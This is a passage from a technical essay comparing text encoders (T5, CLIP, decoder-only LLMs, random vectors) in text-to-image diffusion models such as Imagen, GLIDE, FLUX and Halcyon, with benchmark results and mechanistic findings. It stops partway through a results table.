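Imagen's text encoder comes from T5-XXL, which was trained on about 800 gigabytes of web text. T5's training procedure deletes short stretches of a text. An encoder turns what remains into vectors, and a decoder uses them to predict the missing words. Imagen keeps only the encoder, which has 4.6 billion parameters, and freezes its weights. A diffusion model with 2 billion parameters uses the vectors to make a small image, which two more diffusion models enlarge, as in unCLIP.

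On MS-COCO, Imagen had an FID of 7.27, well below those of DALL-E 2 and GLIDE. Human raters also preferred it to both. This was strong evidence against the idea that a good generator needed CLIP's embeddings, but it doesn't show that T5 caused the improvement. Imagen also had different training data and a new sampling method, and the sampling method alone could have improved how well images matched their prompts.

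That method, dynamic thresholding, solves a problem with classifier-free guidance. Strong guidance makes images fit the prompt better but pushes predicted pixel values outside their normal range of −1 to 1, which produces garish colours. Cutting the values off at 1 would erase the difference between, for example, 1.2 and 1.5. Imagen instead finds a high percentile $s$ of the absolute pixel values. If $s$ is greater than 1, it limits values to the range $-s$ to $s$ and divides them all by $s$. With $s = 1.6$, 1.2 and 1.5 become 0.75 and 0.94. Imagen could therefore use much stronger guidance than its rivals without spoiling the image.

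The paper's experiments on Imagen's components are more informative about the encoder. A generator that received one pooled vector per prompt did noticeably worse than one that used cross-attention over individual token vectors. This supports the suspicion that LAFITE's design put RoBERTa at a disadvantage.

Saharia and colleagues also found that enlarging the text encoder helped considerably more than enlarging the diffusion model, but the two size ranges were very different. The diffusion models went from 300 million to 2 billion parameters, roughly a sevenfold increase, while the T5 family runs from about 60 million to 11 billion, counting the decoders. The result supports using a large frozen encoder, especially since one can compute its vectors before training begins. People often cite it as evidence that language understanding was the bottleneck, but the difference in ranges means it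 doesn't show that adding a parameter to the encoder helps more than adding one to the generator.

### Swapping T5 for CLIP

To compare encoders, the Imagen team trained several 300-million-parameter diffusion models, each with a different frozen text encoder. They tested two sizes of BERT (an older language model trained on about 20 gigabytes of text), five sizes of T5, and the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. For CLIP, they used the token vectors from the next-to-last layer, so it also supplied one vector per token. They sampled from the models at 13 guidance scales between 1 and 10 and compared the resulting curves of FID and CLIP score, a good precaution against mistaking a difference in guidance for a difference between encoders.

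T5-XXL and CLIP performed about equally well on MS-COCO. But MS-COCO's captions are mostly simple descriptions of everyday scenes, so a better encoder has little room to improve the results. When raters judged how well captions described images, the full Imagen system's images scored 91.4 out of 100 and the original photographs scored 91.9.

The team therefore wrote DrawBench, a set of about 200 harder prompts in 11 categories. Some test counting ("Three cats and one dog sitting on the grass") or spatial relations, while others contain unlikely scenes ("A horse riding an astronaut"), rare words or spelling mistakes. The small models did badly on these prompts, so the team trained two new ones with a billion parameters each, one with T5-XXL and the other with CLIP. For each prompt, raters compared eight images from each model and chose the better set or said they had no preference. Each category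 had 25 raters, and in all 11 categories they preferred the T5-XXL model for matching the prompt. That model also did better on image quality, but by a smaller margin.

Some of the categories favour a language model, since hundreds of gigabytes of web text probably contain more rare words and misspellings than CLIP's training captions do. But T5 also did better than CLIP on colours, counts and positions, where the words are common and the difficulty is in how they combine.

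The experiment's main weakness is that T5-XXL's text encoder is 37 times as large as CLIP ViT-L/14's, which has about 123 million parameters. The team compared only T5-XXL with CLIP on DrawBench, so those results can't separate the effect of language-model training from the effect of size. On MS-COCO, larger versions of T5 gave better results, but the largest only matched CLIP. This implies that the T5 versions close to CLIP in size did worse than CLIP.

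The difference in size is a serious objection to the claim that predicting missing words teaches an encoder more than matching captions to images does. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that builders of generators should use language models, because abundant text is what made a 4.6-billion-parameter encoder worth training. Anyone could download T5-XXL, whereas no CLIP text encoder of that size was available.

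### Comparisons since 2025

Later teams ran the same kind of experiment with newer encoders. In *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) trained 27 generators with 12 text encoders, keeping the architecture, data and training procedure fixed. A large language model (LLM) is the kind of network behind chatbots, and a decoder-only one learns by predicting the next token from the ones before it. In *DiT-Air*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2025) at Apple compared an LLM, T5-XXL and their own CLIP model. In *GRAN-TED*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a quicker way to choose an encoder and then adapted one for image generation.

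| Study | Generator | Training pairs | Text encoders (parameters) | Measure (higher is better unless noted) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | U-Net, about 870 million parameters | 46 million | CLIP ViT-H/14 (354 million); T5-XXL (4.7 billion); four LLMs (7 to 9 billion) | VQAScore on GenAI-Bench | CLIP 0.622; T5 0.741; LLMs 0.675 to 0.710 from the last layer |
| Chen and colleagues | Diffusion transformer, 321 million parameters | 1.5 billion | Apple's CLIP (335 million); T5-XXL (4.7 billion); Apple's LLM (2.8 billion) | GenEval; T2I-CompBench | CLIP 70.4 and 51.4; T5 65.3 and 48.0; LLM 72.6 and 48.6 |
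| Li and colleagues | Lumina-Image 2.0, 2 billion parameters | Private set | UMT5-XXL (5 billion); Qwen3-8B (8 billion) | GenAI-Bench | UMT5 54.67; Qwen3 72.42, both from the last layer |
| *Yuan-TecSwin* | U-Net with transformer blocks | Not stated for this test | Multilingual CLIP; T5-XXL | FID on MS-COCO (lower is better) | "Similar"; no figures |

The scores in different rows are not comparable. Even the scores in the two rows that use GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 difficult prompts, come from different evaluation procedures.

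VQAScore, the measure in the first row, uses a model that can answer questions about images, which in Wang and colleagues' tests was GPT-4o. The model is asked whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the probability it gives to the answer "yes". The difference of 0.119 between CLIP and T5 is far larger than the random variation they measured, which was at most 0.004. T5's lead varied with the type of prompt. It was 0.078 for prompts about scenes and 0.250 for prompts that require the generator to treat similar objects differently, such as giving a banana to one of two apes. This agrees with Imagen's results, where the encoders tied on simple captions and differed on hard ones.

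The size of the difference depends on the judge, though. With VQAScore's original judge model, CLIP scored 0.761 and T5 scored 0.795, which shrank the difference to 0.034. Wang and colleagues preferred GPT-4o because the older judge's scores did not separate similar generators well. T5 scores higher with either judge, but with the older one, CLIP scores almost the same as several LLMs 20 times its size.

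CLIP had another disadvantage in this experiment. Its text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, but Wang and colleagues used an LLM to lengthen both the training captions and the test prompts. They asked for test prompts of 15 to 80 words, and an 80-word prompt usually exceeds 77 tokens. They told the LLM to start with the original prompt, so the text cut from test prompts would have been mostly added detail. During training, however, CLIP's generator may often have received truncated captions that left out much of what the images showed.

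All the generators in the study used a guidance scale of 7. The choice was fair in that nobody tuned the scale to favour one encoder. But Wang and colleagues warn that guidance affects VQAScore considerably, perhaps more than the encoder does, and a scale of 7 may suit some encoders better than others.

### Getting useful vectors out of an LLM

All four general-purpose LLMs in the first row of the table did better than CLIP but worse than T5, although they were newer and larger than T5. The reason seems to be the choice of layer. An LLM has dozens of layers, each of which produces a vector for every token, and generators usually take the vectors from the last layer. In a decoder-only LLM, the last layers specialise in predicting the next token. For "a red", the most useful vector for prediction might encode that a noun is likely to follow, but an image generator needs information about redness.

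Experiments on the LLM Mistral-7B support this explanation. Vectors from the last layer gave a VQAScore of 0.675, those from the next-to-last layer 0.710, and those from a middle layer 0.725. The vectors that enter the first layer gave only 0.375. These input vectors are fixed for each token, so they do not reflect the rest of the prompt. They also lack word order, because Mistral adds position information inside its attention layers. They therefore give a cross-attention generator little more than an unordered list of words. The low score shows that word order and context matter, but not which matters more.

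Wang and colleagues got the best results by averaging all the layers. Let $h_i$ be the vectors from layer $i$ of $L$ layers. The text vectors that the generator receives are

$$c_{\text{text}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\text{LayerNorm}(h_i)$$

LayerNorm rescales each vector to a standard size. Without it, the last few layers would dominate the average, because vectors tend to grow from layer to layer. With this change, Mistral's score rose from 0.675 to 0.769, well above T5's. T5's score rose only from 0.741 to 0.747, presumably because its encoder was not trained to predict the next token. The best encoder in the study, a version of the LLM Gemma 2 adapted for text search, reached 0.789.

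The way one reads out an encoder can matter almost as much as the choice of encoder. Mistral gained 0.094 from a different readout, compared with the 0.119 gap between CLIP and T5. *Yuan-TecSwin* reports a similar effect for a CLIP-style encoder. Averaging the first layer, the last and one near the end, instead of using the last alone, reduced the FID from 31.23 to 26.03. The test used simple prompts that named the category of an ImageNet picture, so it is unclear how much the change would help with complex prompts.

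The study by Wang and colleagues also shows that size is not enough. One of their encoders, gte-Qwen2, is an LLM with 7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to produce a single good vector per text. It scored 0.482, far below CLIP's 0.622 and the 0.683 of Qwen2, the LLM from which it came. Wang and colleagues suspect that this fine-tuning damaged the vectors of individual tokens, but two other LLMs improved after similar fine-tuning. Among the smaller models, Gemma2-2B scored 0.640 and Qwen2-1.5B scored 0.655, only slightly above CLIP despite having at least four times as many parameters. These are last-layer scores, and averaging across layers would probably have raised them.

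### Apple's result in favour of CLIP

Chen and colleagues' experiments produced nearly the opposite ranking. Their CLIP beat T5-XXL on every benchmark, although its text encoder was one fourteenth the size. It also beat the LLM on most benchmarks and matched its FID of 16.0. The LLM did better on GenEval, which uses an object detector to check whether the objects in a prompt appear in the right number, position and colour.

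CLIP's wins on CLIP score and PickScore deserve little weight. PickScore is itself a version of CLIP, trained further to predict which images people like, and a generator that gets its text vectors from one CLIP may well produce images that other CLIPs score highly. But this can't explain why CLIP beat T5 by five points on GenEval, or by more than three on T2I-CompBench, a benchmark of prompts that combine several objects and properties.

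In their preferred version of CLIP, Chen and colleagues at Apple made the text encoder bidirectional, which improved its results but does not explain why CLIP beat T5-XXL. In OpenAI's text encoder, each token's vector can depend only on the tokens before it, so in "a cube that is red", the vector for "cube" contains nothing about red. In a bidirectional encoder, every token can use the whole prompt. This change raised the GenEval score from 68.3 to 70.4, although the two versions were about equally good at classifying images and finding the right caption. The one-directional version already outscored T5-XXL, which scored 65.3.

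The LLM's scores improved when Chen and colleagues combined two of its layers, one from the middle and one about three quarters of the way through. Its GenEval score rose from 72.6 to 73.0, and its T2I-CompBench score rose from 48.6 to 50.7, less than a point behind CLIP's 51.4. The team used both encoders for their largest generator.

*Yuan-TecSwin* is much weaker evidence for CLIP. It uses a multilingual CLIP because T5-XXL gave similar results on MS-COCO with many more parameters, and because it assumes that prompts are rarely long or complex. The generator was also meant to understand Chinese. Imagen's encoders also tied on MS-COCO, so this result does not contradict Imagen's. The comparison of sizes, 11 billion parameters for T5-XXL against 63 million for CLIP, is misleading because the larger number includes T5's decoder and the chosen encoder builds on XLM-RoBERTa Large, which has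 about 560 million parameters. XLM-RoBERTa is a language model trained on text in about 100 languages, so this CLIP also benefited from language-model pretraining.

### Why the rankings differ

Wang et al. and Chen et al. both used T5-XXL and a CLIP model with about 350 million parameters, but they got opposite results. Several differences between the experiments could explain this.

One difference is the quality of the CLIP models. Apple's classified 80.6% of ImageNet pictures correctly without training on that task, while the best of OpenAI's original models managed 76.2%. A better CLIP model may also have better text vectors. But Apple's two versions had the same ImageNet accuracy and different GenEval scores, so ImageNet accuracy doesn't reliably predict how useful a text encoder will be.

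The generators also use text differently. The U-Net of Wang and colleagues reads the text vectors but doesn't update them as the image changes. Apple's generator puts text and image tokens into one sequence and updates both in every layer. It can therefore learn how the words of a prompt relate to one another, which would make up for some of what a simple text encoder misses. It also had over 30 times as many training pairs to learn this from. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the generator of Li and colleagues also processes text and image tokens together, and the choice of encoder still made a very large difference.

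Another possibility is that Apple's generator made better use of CLIP's pooled vector, a single vector for the whole prompt that CLIP was trained to produce. Apple's generator receives this vector as well as the token vectors, while the main experiments of Wang and colleagues used only token vectors. However, when they added a pooled vector for two LLMs adapted for text search, which also specialise in pooled vectors, one score stayed at 0.737 and the other fell from 0.710 to 0.698. If the pooled vector were the main reason for Apple's result, it would probably have helped here too.

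The evidence on T5 is just as inconsistent. T5 beat the last layers of all four general-purpose LLMs in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but Li and colleagues found that UMT5-XXL, a multilingual relative of T5-XXL, did far worse than every LLM they tested. This may be partly because Li and colleagues used newer LLMs. Multilingual training may also have weakened UMT5's English.

Nobody has exchanged these components one at a time, for instance by putting Apple's CLIP into the generator of Wang and colleagues. The comparisons agree most about LLMs. With well-chosen layers, LLMs beat T5 in all three sets of experiments, and they beat or nearly equalled CLIP wherever a team tested both and measured prompt-following with something other than a CLIP model. The comparison by Zeng and colleagues fits this pattern, since encoders derived from language models outperformed FG-CLIP 2. T5 has a weaker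 record, so the result that made Imagen famous is a less secure example of the general claim than the results from later LLMs.

### Testing encoders without a generator

Each of these comparisons requires training a new generator for every encoder, which took Wang and colleagues about a week on 32 graphics processors. Li and colleagues devised a test, TED-6K, that takes about four minutes. It has 6,641 items, each with a detailed caption, a true statement about the scene and several false statements that look similar to the true one. Testing an encoder involves training a small attention network to condense the encoder's token vectors into one vector per text. The encoder passes an item if the caption's vector is more similar to the true statement's vector than to any false statement's vector.

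Across eight encoders, scores on this test correlated at 0.99 with the GenAI-Bench scores of generators trained with those encoders. The correlation is still about 0.96 without UMT5-XXL, which came last by a wide margin on both.

Li and colleagues didn't train a generator with CLIP, but they ran the short test on AltCLIP, a version of CLIP whose text encoder was replaced with a multilingual language model. With vectors from the last layer, AltCLIP scored 47.15 and UMT5-XXL 44.60, while the LLMs scored between 52.8 and 55.1. Chen and colleagues found the same order on GenEval, with the LLM first, then CLIP, then T5.

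They then tried to improve the best candidate, Qwen3-VL-8B, which is a vision-language model: an LLM that also accepts images. They fine-tuned it on questions about the content of images and videos, and replaced the plain average of layers with a weighted one:

$$c_{\text{text}} = \sum_{i=1}^{L}\alpha_i\,\text{LayerNorm}(h_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp(w_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{L}\exp(w_j)}$$

Learning the weights $w_i$ along with the generator at first made the result slightly worse, with a GenAI-Bench score of 75.94 compared with 76.17 for the plain average. The weights never settled, so the generator had to keep adapting to changing text vectors. When the team froze the weights after two thirds of the training, the score rose to 77.01, and using the fine-tuned encoder raised it to 77.41. These gains are small compared with the 18-point gap between UMT5 and Qwen3, which suggests that choosing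 a good encoder matters far more than adapting it.

### The encoders of current systems

Developers first used language models alongside CLIP and later began to leave CLIP out. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (Shin, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) lists the encoders of the Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 models, and the following table adds later systems.

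| System | Year | Text encoders |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 2023 | Two CLIP-style encoders |
| Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5 | 2024 | The same two and T5-XXL |
| FLUX.1 | 2024 | CLIP ViT-L and T5-XXL |
| Qwen-Image | 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model |
| FLUX.2 [dev] | 2025 | A Mistral vision-language model with 24 billion parameters |
| FLUX.2 [klein] | 2026 | Qwen3, a text-only LLM |

Stable Diffusion 3 receives up to 77 token vectors from its CLIP encoders and 256 from T5. Shin and colleagues examined which parts of the image its attention layers associate with each word, and found that the regions were usually more precise for T5's vectors than for CLIP's. More precise regions are useful for editing a single object, but they don't show how much each encoder contributes to image quality.

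In FLUX.1, CLIP has a very limited role. Black Forest Labs published the model's code without a full technical description, and *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (Greenberg, 2025) reconstructed the design from it. The generator adds CLIP's single pooled vector to the vectors for the noise level and guidance scale, then uses the sum to adjust its layers. The pooled vector therefore affects the whole image in the same way. It can convey the general subject or style, while up to 512 vectors from T5 carry the individual words.

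Qwen-Image, which Alibaba released in August 2025, and the FLUX.2 models have no CLIP text encoder, which shows that a generator doesn't need one. They are less useful for comparing the training methods, because developers have other reasons to prefer a vision-language model. It can handle long prompts and several languages, and for photo editing it can process both the photograph and the user's instructions.

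### Whether vision-language encoders are free of contrastive training

A vision-language model usually combines an LLM with an image encoder, which has often been pretrained contrastively. Alibaba's technical report on Qwen2.5-VL lists CLIP pretraining as the first stage in training the model's image encoder. The image encoder in Qwen3-VL, the model GRAN-TED builds on, started from SigLIP 2, a relative of CLIP trained to classify whether an image and a caption match. So a generator without a CLIP text encoder may still use a model that was trained partly with a contrastive objective.

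When the prompt is only text, however, the image encoder does not run, so contrastive training can affect the text vectors only indirectly, through the LLM's weights. Those weights adjusted to the image encoder's features, which came partly from contrastive training, while the vision-language model was learning to describe images and answer questions about them.

Whether this visual training makes an LLM a better text encoder is uncertain. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-VL-8B in a video generator. Using the last layer of each, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 70.59 on GenAI-Bench and Qwen3-8B scored 65.13. On TED-6K, the visually trained model led by a point when they averaged the layers, but the 4-billion-parameter versions scored almost the same. Chen and colleagues at Apple found that their text-only LLM scored higher than a multimodal one on GenEval (72.6 against 70.0) and slightly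 lower on T2I-CompBench (48.6 against 49.2).

Even a clear benefit might not be due to CLIP. It could come from the captions and questions used to train the vision-language model, which would have taught the LLM about visual matters with any good image encoder. Separating the two explanations would require training two vision-language models that differ only in whether the image encoder was trained contrastively, then comparing them as text encoders. In any case, FLUX.2 [klein] shows that a developer can skip visual training of the text encoder altogether.

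### Why text-only training might carry over to images

A text-only model can help generate images partly because people write a great deal about how things look. A model that predicts missing words has to learn that lemons are yellow and that riders sit on horses. Things that resemble each other also tend to appear in similar sentences, so a language model gives "leopard" and "jaguar" similar vectors, and a generator that has learned to draw one can learn to draw the other more easily.

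In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose a more ambitious version of this idea, in which neural networks' internal representations become more alike as the networks become larger and better, even when some learn from images and others from text. The name alludes to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, images and texts are shadows of the same world, and a good enough model of either would recover that world's structure.

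Their mathematical argument concerns an idealised contrastive learner that gets only one kind of data and learns which observations tend to occur together. Let $x_a$ and $x_b$ be two observations and $f$ the encoder. After perfect training, the dot product of their embeddings is

$$f(x_a)\cdot f(x_b) = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + \text{constant}$$

The fraction compares how often two things occur together with how often they would by chance. Suppose that beaches and parasols each occur in 10% of scenes and occur together in 5%. By chance they would occur together in 1%, so the fraction is 5 and its logarithm is about 1.6. For unrelated things, the logarithm would be 0. Now suppose that every event in the world corresponds to exactly one image and exactly one text. The probabilities would then be the same for images as for texts, and so would the dot products. The two encoders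 would learn the same arrangement of embeddings, up to a rotation or reflection, even without training on captioned images.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of an exact correspondence is false for ordinary captions. "A dog on a beach" fits many photographs, and no photograph shows what a word like "nevertheless" means. The derivation also describes contrastive learners, so applying it to T5 or an LLM requires also assuming that predicting words leads to a similar result.

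Huh and colleagues found suggestive but modest evidence for this hypothesis. They took captioned images, used a vision model to find each image's nearest neighbours and a language model to find its caption's, and measured how much the two sets overlapped. Better language models matched vision models more closely, as the hypothesis predicts, but the highest score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. With ten neighbours per item, that score would mean that fewer than two were shared on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference in what the models represent.

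Experiments with image generators give the hypothesis only weak support. Larger language models usually make better text encoders. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemma 2 improved from 0.640 to 0.710 as its size grew from 2 to 9 billion parameters. But a larger model is also better at matching adjectives to nouns, which would help a generator even if the model's representations were nothing like those of a vision model. When the small CLIP beat T5-XXL at Apple, training on images helped more than a great deal of additional text.

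Even if the hypothesis were entirely correct, it would not explain how a generator learns which visual features go with which words. Two representations can have the same structure without anything to show which point in one corresponds to which point in the other. A language model may place "red" between "orange" and "purple", but nothing in its training connects any of these words to a colour on a screen. Imagen's text encoder stayed frozen, so only its diffusion models could have learned that connection, from their captioned training images.

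## The view that the generator learns the link from its own training pairs

On the third view, Imagen's diffusion models learned nearly all of the link between words and pictures from captioned images, and the text encoder only has to supply the prompt's words in a form they can use.

The denoising loss rewards this learning by an amount that one can write down exactly. Let $\epsilon^*(x_t)$ be the best possible prediction of the noise from the noisy image alone, and $\epsilon^*(x_t,c)$ the best prediction from the noisy image and its caption. Each is the average of the noise over all the cases that fit the available information, so their errors differ by

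$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon^*(x_t)\rVert^2-\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon^*(x_t,c)\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\lVert\epsilon^*(x_t,c)-\epsilon^*(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The right-hand side is the mean squared difference between the predictions with and without the caption, the same difference that classifier-free guidance amplifies. It is zero when captions are unrelated to their images, and it grows as captions give more information about them. A pretrained encoder can make the best prediction easier to learn, but it can't increase this quantity, because the best prediction is the same for any encoding that gives different captions different vectors.

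### What the four cited systems used

Daunhawer and colleagues cite four papers when they credit CLIP with contributing to text-to-image generation. Only one of the four systems in those papers needs CLIP in order to follow a prompt.

| System | What processed the prompt | What CLIP did |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E (2021) | The generator itself, a transformer trained on sequences of text and image tokens | Ranked finished samples |
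| Latent diffusion (2021) | A transformer trained together with the generator | Nothing inside the system |
| unCLIP (2022) | CLIP's text encoder, along with text transformers trained for the system | Supplied the image embedding that the decoder turns into a picture |
| Imagen (2022) | The frozen encoder of T5-XXL | Served as a rival encoder in tests and as a measure of results |

Latent diffusion is easy to misremember because Stable Diffusion, which grew out of it, does use CLIP's text encoder, as *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) describes. The text-to-image model in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* had its own text transformer, which learned jointly with the generator from LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs. This transformer took BERT tokens as input, but BERT's tokenizer is only a fixed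 list of words and word fragments, so the model got none of BERT's language training. With guidance it reached an FID of 12.63 on MS-COCO, close to GLIDE's 12.24, with far fewer parameters. (CLIP had helped to filter LAION-400M, which is a different kind of contribution.)

Daunhawer and colleagues wrote only of a "contribution", and ranking samples is one. Nichol and colleagues' comparison of GLIDE with DALL-E gives an estimate of its size. Raters preferred GLIDE's images for caption match 80% of the time without CLIP ranking, and 69% of the time when CLIP picked DALL-E's best samples. For photorealism, the preference for GLIDE went from 84% to 87%, so CLIP's ranking made DALL-E's images fit their captions better but didn't make them look more real.

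### GLIDE's text encoder

GLIDE is the best early example of a generator that learned the link from its own pairs. Its text encoder, a 24-layer transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, started from random weights. The encoder's output enters the image network, which has about 2.3 billion parameters, in two ways. The last token's vector replaces the category label that earlier models received, and it affects the whole image. The vectors of all the tokens go into every attention layer, where each part of the image can draw on particular words.

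The denoising loss trained the text encoder and the image network together, so if a confusing text vector led to a poor prediction of the noise, training adjusted both. A frozen encoder can't change in this way. The joint training took a lot of computation, though. GLIDE trained for 2.5 million steps on batches of 2,048 pairs, which comes to about 5.1 billion pairs, or roughly 20 passes through its 250 million images.

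### CLIP's judgement against the generator's own

Nichol and colleagues then tested whether CLIP could improve on what GLIDE had learned. They gave GLIDE the caption in every case and drew samples with no guidance, with CLIP guidance and with classifier-free guidance. CLIP guidance added CLIP's estimate of how well the image matched the caption, while classifier-free guidance relied on GLIDE's own estimate.

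By CLIP score, CLIP guidance looked better. The team suspected that it was finding images that exploit CLIP's weaknesses without matching the caption any better, so they asked people to compare pairs of images. They chose the best guidance scale for each method beforehand and turned the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. If two methods have scores $\sigma_i$ and $\sigma_j$, the expected share of wins for method $i$ is

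$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_j-\sigma_i)/400}}$$

| Elo score for | No guidance | CLIP guidance | Classifier-free guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photorealism | −88.6 | −73.2 | 82.7 |
| Caption match | −106.2 | 29.3 | 110.9 |

Classifier-free guidance leads CLIP guidance by 155.9 points for photorealism and 81.6 for caption match. By the formula, it would win about 71% and 62% of comparisons, respectively. The generator's own estimate was therefore a better guide than CLIP's, even for matching captions, the task CLIP was trained on. Lack of training doesn't explain CLIP's weaker result, because the team trained this CLIP on noisy images for the purpose, using about 12.8 billion pairs counting repeats, more than twice as many as were used to train GLIDE.

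CLIP guidance still improved caption match much more than no guidance, with an expected win rate of 69%, so CLIP helped even a generator that had already received the caption. And the experiment tests CLIP only as a way to steer generation, so it doesn't show whether GLIDE would have done better or worse with CLIP's frozen text encoder in place of its own.

### How much of DALL-E 2 was GLIDE

DALL-E 2 is the most famous system built on CLIP, but there is a good case that most of its quality came from GLIDE and from scale. Its decoder is essentially a GLIDE model with CLIP's image embedding as an extra input. Few people outside OpenAI had been able to try the full GLIDE, because the company released only a 300-million-parameter version trained on data with all images of people removed. DALL-E 2 therefore looked like a bigger leap than it was. It also produced images 1,024 pixels wide, four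 times the width of GLIDE's.

Scale does matter in this family of models. Nichol and colleagues trained a 300-million-parameter GLIDE on the full data and compared it with the 3.5-billion-parameter version, both with classifier-free guidance. Based on the Elo scores, the large model would win about 65% of comparisons for photorealism and 60% for caption match. The small model often attached properties to the wrong objects, a mistake the large one made less often. Classifier-free guidance helped even more than a tenfold increase in size, and neither improvement involves CLIP.

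The best evidence against this view is that unCLIP, the model behind DALL-E 2, produced much more diverse images than GLIDE. But GLIDE's images matched their captions slightly better. The comparison therefore supports the claim that CLIP's image embedding helps produce varied images, but gives little support to the claim that DALL-E 2 learned what words mean from CLIP.

### Random vectors in place of a text encoder

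GLIDE had its own large text encoder, so it doesn't show how much a generator can do without one. Wang, Fan and Pan (2026), in *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, tested a generator that received random vectors for the text. They made 10,000 simple images, each with two shapes on a grey background. They wrote captions of the form "red triangle is above blue circle", using three shapes, two colours and several phrasings for each spatial relation. They then trained diffusion transformers from scratch on these pairs with different sources of text vectors.

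For the random version, they drew one vector $e_w$ of 4,096 numbers for each token $w$ and never changed it. To mark word order, they added a fixed pattern $p_k$ for position $k$:

$$\tilde{e}_k = e_{w_k} + \tfrac{1}{6}\,p_k$$

The factor of one sixth makes the two parts about equally long. These vectors identify each word and its place in the caption but contain nothing about meaning or grammar, so "red" is no closer to "blue" than to "above".

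| Text vectors | Right colour on each shape | Right relation | Right relation with "the" before the second object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with positions | 85.5% | 84.3% | 86.2% |
| Random, without positions | 41.5% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
| T5-XXL | 82.0% | 80.8% | 49.8% |
| CLIP (OpenCLIP ViT-bigG) | 77.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% |

The figures are for the largest generator. Random vectors with positions did at least as well as T5 and CLIP, although none of the three reached the "near-perfect" accuracy reported in the paper's abstract. CLIP's slightly lower score probably means little, because with a smaller generator all three encodings scored between 81% and 83% on relations.

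Without word positions, the generator still drew the right shapes and colours but combined them roughly at random. About half of the otherwise good images had the colours on the right shapes, and about half of those had the objects in the right places, which is close to what chance would produce. Word order was the only thing the generator couldn't do without, since "red square above blue circle" and "blue circle above red square" contain the same words.

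### How the generator reads the random vectors

Wang, Fan and Pan also traced how the generator places the objects. Attention layers consist of several parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. In the generator with random vectors, two heads largely determine where the objects go.

One head, in an early layer, connects positions in the image with the word for the relation. Its attention score for location $p$ and relation word $r$ is, in essence,

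$$\text{score}(p,r) = (W_q E_p)\cdot(W_k e_r)$$

where $E_p$ encodes the location, $e_r$ is the word's vector after a small learned network has transformed it, and $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices. For "above", the score rises smoothly towards the top of the picture. For "below and to the right", the map is the sum of the maps for "below" and "right". The head uses these scores to mark the region where the first object belongs, and it is active from the first denoising step, when the image is still pure noise.

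A second head becomes active a few steps later. In the marked region, it attends to the word for the first shape and brings in the features of, say, a square. The other object gets its shape in the same way.

To check that these heads cause the result, the team switched off parts of them. Cutting the first head's attention to relation words reduced relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, while doing the same to other heads had almost no effect. Cutting the second head's attention to shape words reduced shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. The marks from the first head were enough to direct the second head's attention to the word "square". The smallest generator, with only three layers, never developed the first head and got fewer than 10% of relations right.

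The generator with T5 learned a different method. T5 mixes information between words, so its vector for the second shape contains the relation, and the generator made little use of the relation word's own vector. The team could move an object by subtracting the "lower left" component from the second shape's vector and adding a "lower right" component. This shortcut sped up learning but was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object changed its vector so that the generator processed it as a different relation, and accuracy fell from 81% to 50%. The CLIP version also got the relation from the shape words, but adding "the" barely reduced its accuracy.

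### From toy captions to real ones

The experiment shows that a generator can learn grammar-like relations from pairs alone, but under very favourable conditions. The captions use only a few dozen words, and the generator went through the images 4,000 times, so it had plenty of examples of every word. Web captions contain many words that occur only a few times, and with random vectors, nothing the generator learned about leopards would carry over to jaguars.

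The team also examined PixArt-Sigma, a generator trained on real images. It handled spatial relations so poorly that only 8 of 30 object pairs gave usable results. For the prompt "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the spatial information came from the relation word and some from the nouns. Three attention heads seemed relevant. This result comes from only one prompt, but it suggests that not every generator works like the T5 model, which ignored the relation word.

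Spingarn and colleagues provide better evidence about full-size generators. They removed context from the text vectors of Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and FLUX.2 by averaging the encoder's vectors for each word across unrelated sentences where it appears in the same position as in the prompt. In "a red cube", the averaged vector for "cube" still represents a cube in third place but contains nothing about red. A vision-language model rated the resulting images about as good as normal ones overall, even for prompts about counting, positions and attribute binding. The generators still distinguished "a white box on a black box" from the reverse.

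This result is surprising given how fragile the T5 model was in the toy experiment. The variety of real captions may explain the difference. A generator trained on one sentence pattern can rely on a single word's vector, but doing so would often cause errors for a generator trained on millions of differently phrased captions.

The results from Spingarn and colleagues support only half of the third view, however. Their generators worked out how the words of a prompt fit together, but the averaged vectors came from a pretrained encoder and kept what it had learned about each word. Spingarn and colleagues also left out the DrawBench prompts with rare words and misspellings, where a pretrained encoder would help most, because the generators often failed on them even with the full vectors.

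### A modern generator without language pretraining

Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues tested the view at a more realistic scale in *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026). Their generator, Halcyon, is a single transformer that starts from random weights. It turns each image into 1,024 tokens, puts them after the caption's tokens, and learns to predict the next token, as DALL-E did. Its only text is about 4.5 billion tokens of captions from 100 million image-text pairs. By comparison, Qwen3, the language model in one of the rival systems, learned from 36 trillion tokens.

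The team trained the rivals' image generators on the same pairs and compared the results using a Fréchet distance, a measure like FID.

| System | Source of text vectors | Parameters (text + image) | Fréchet distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
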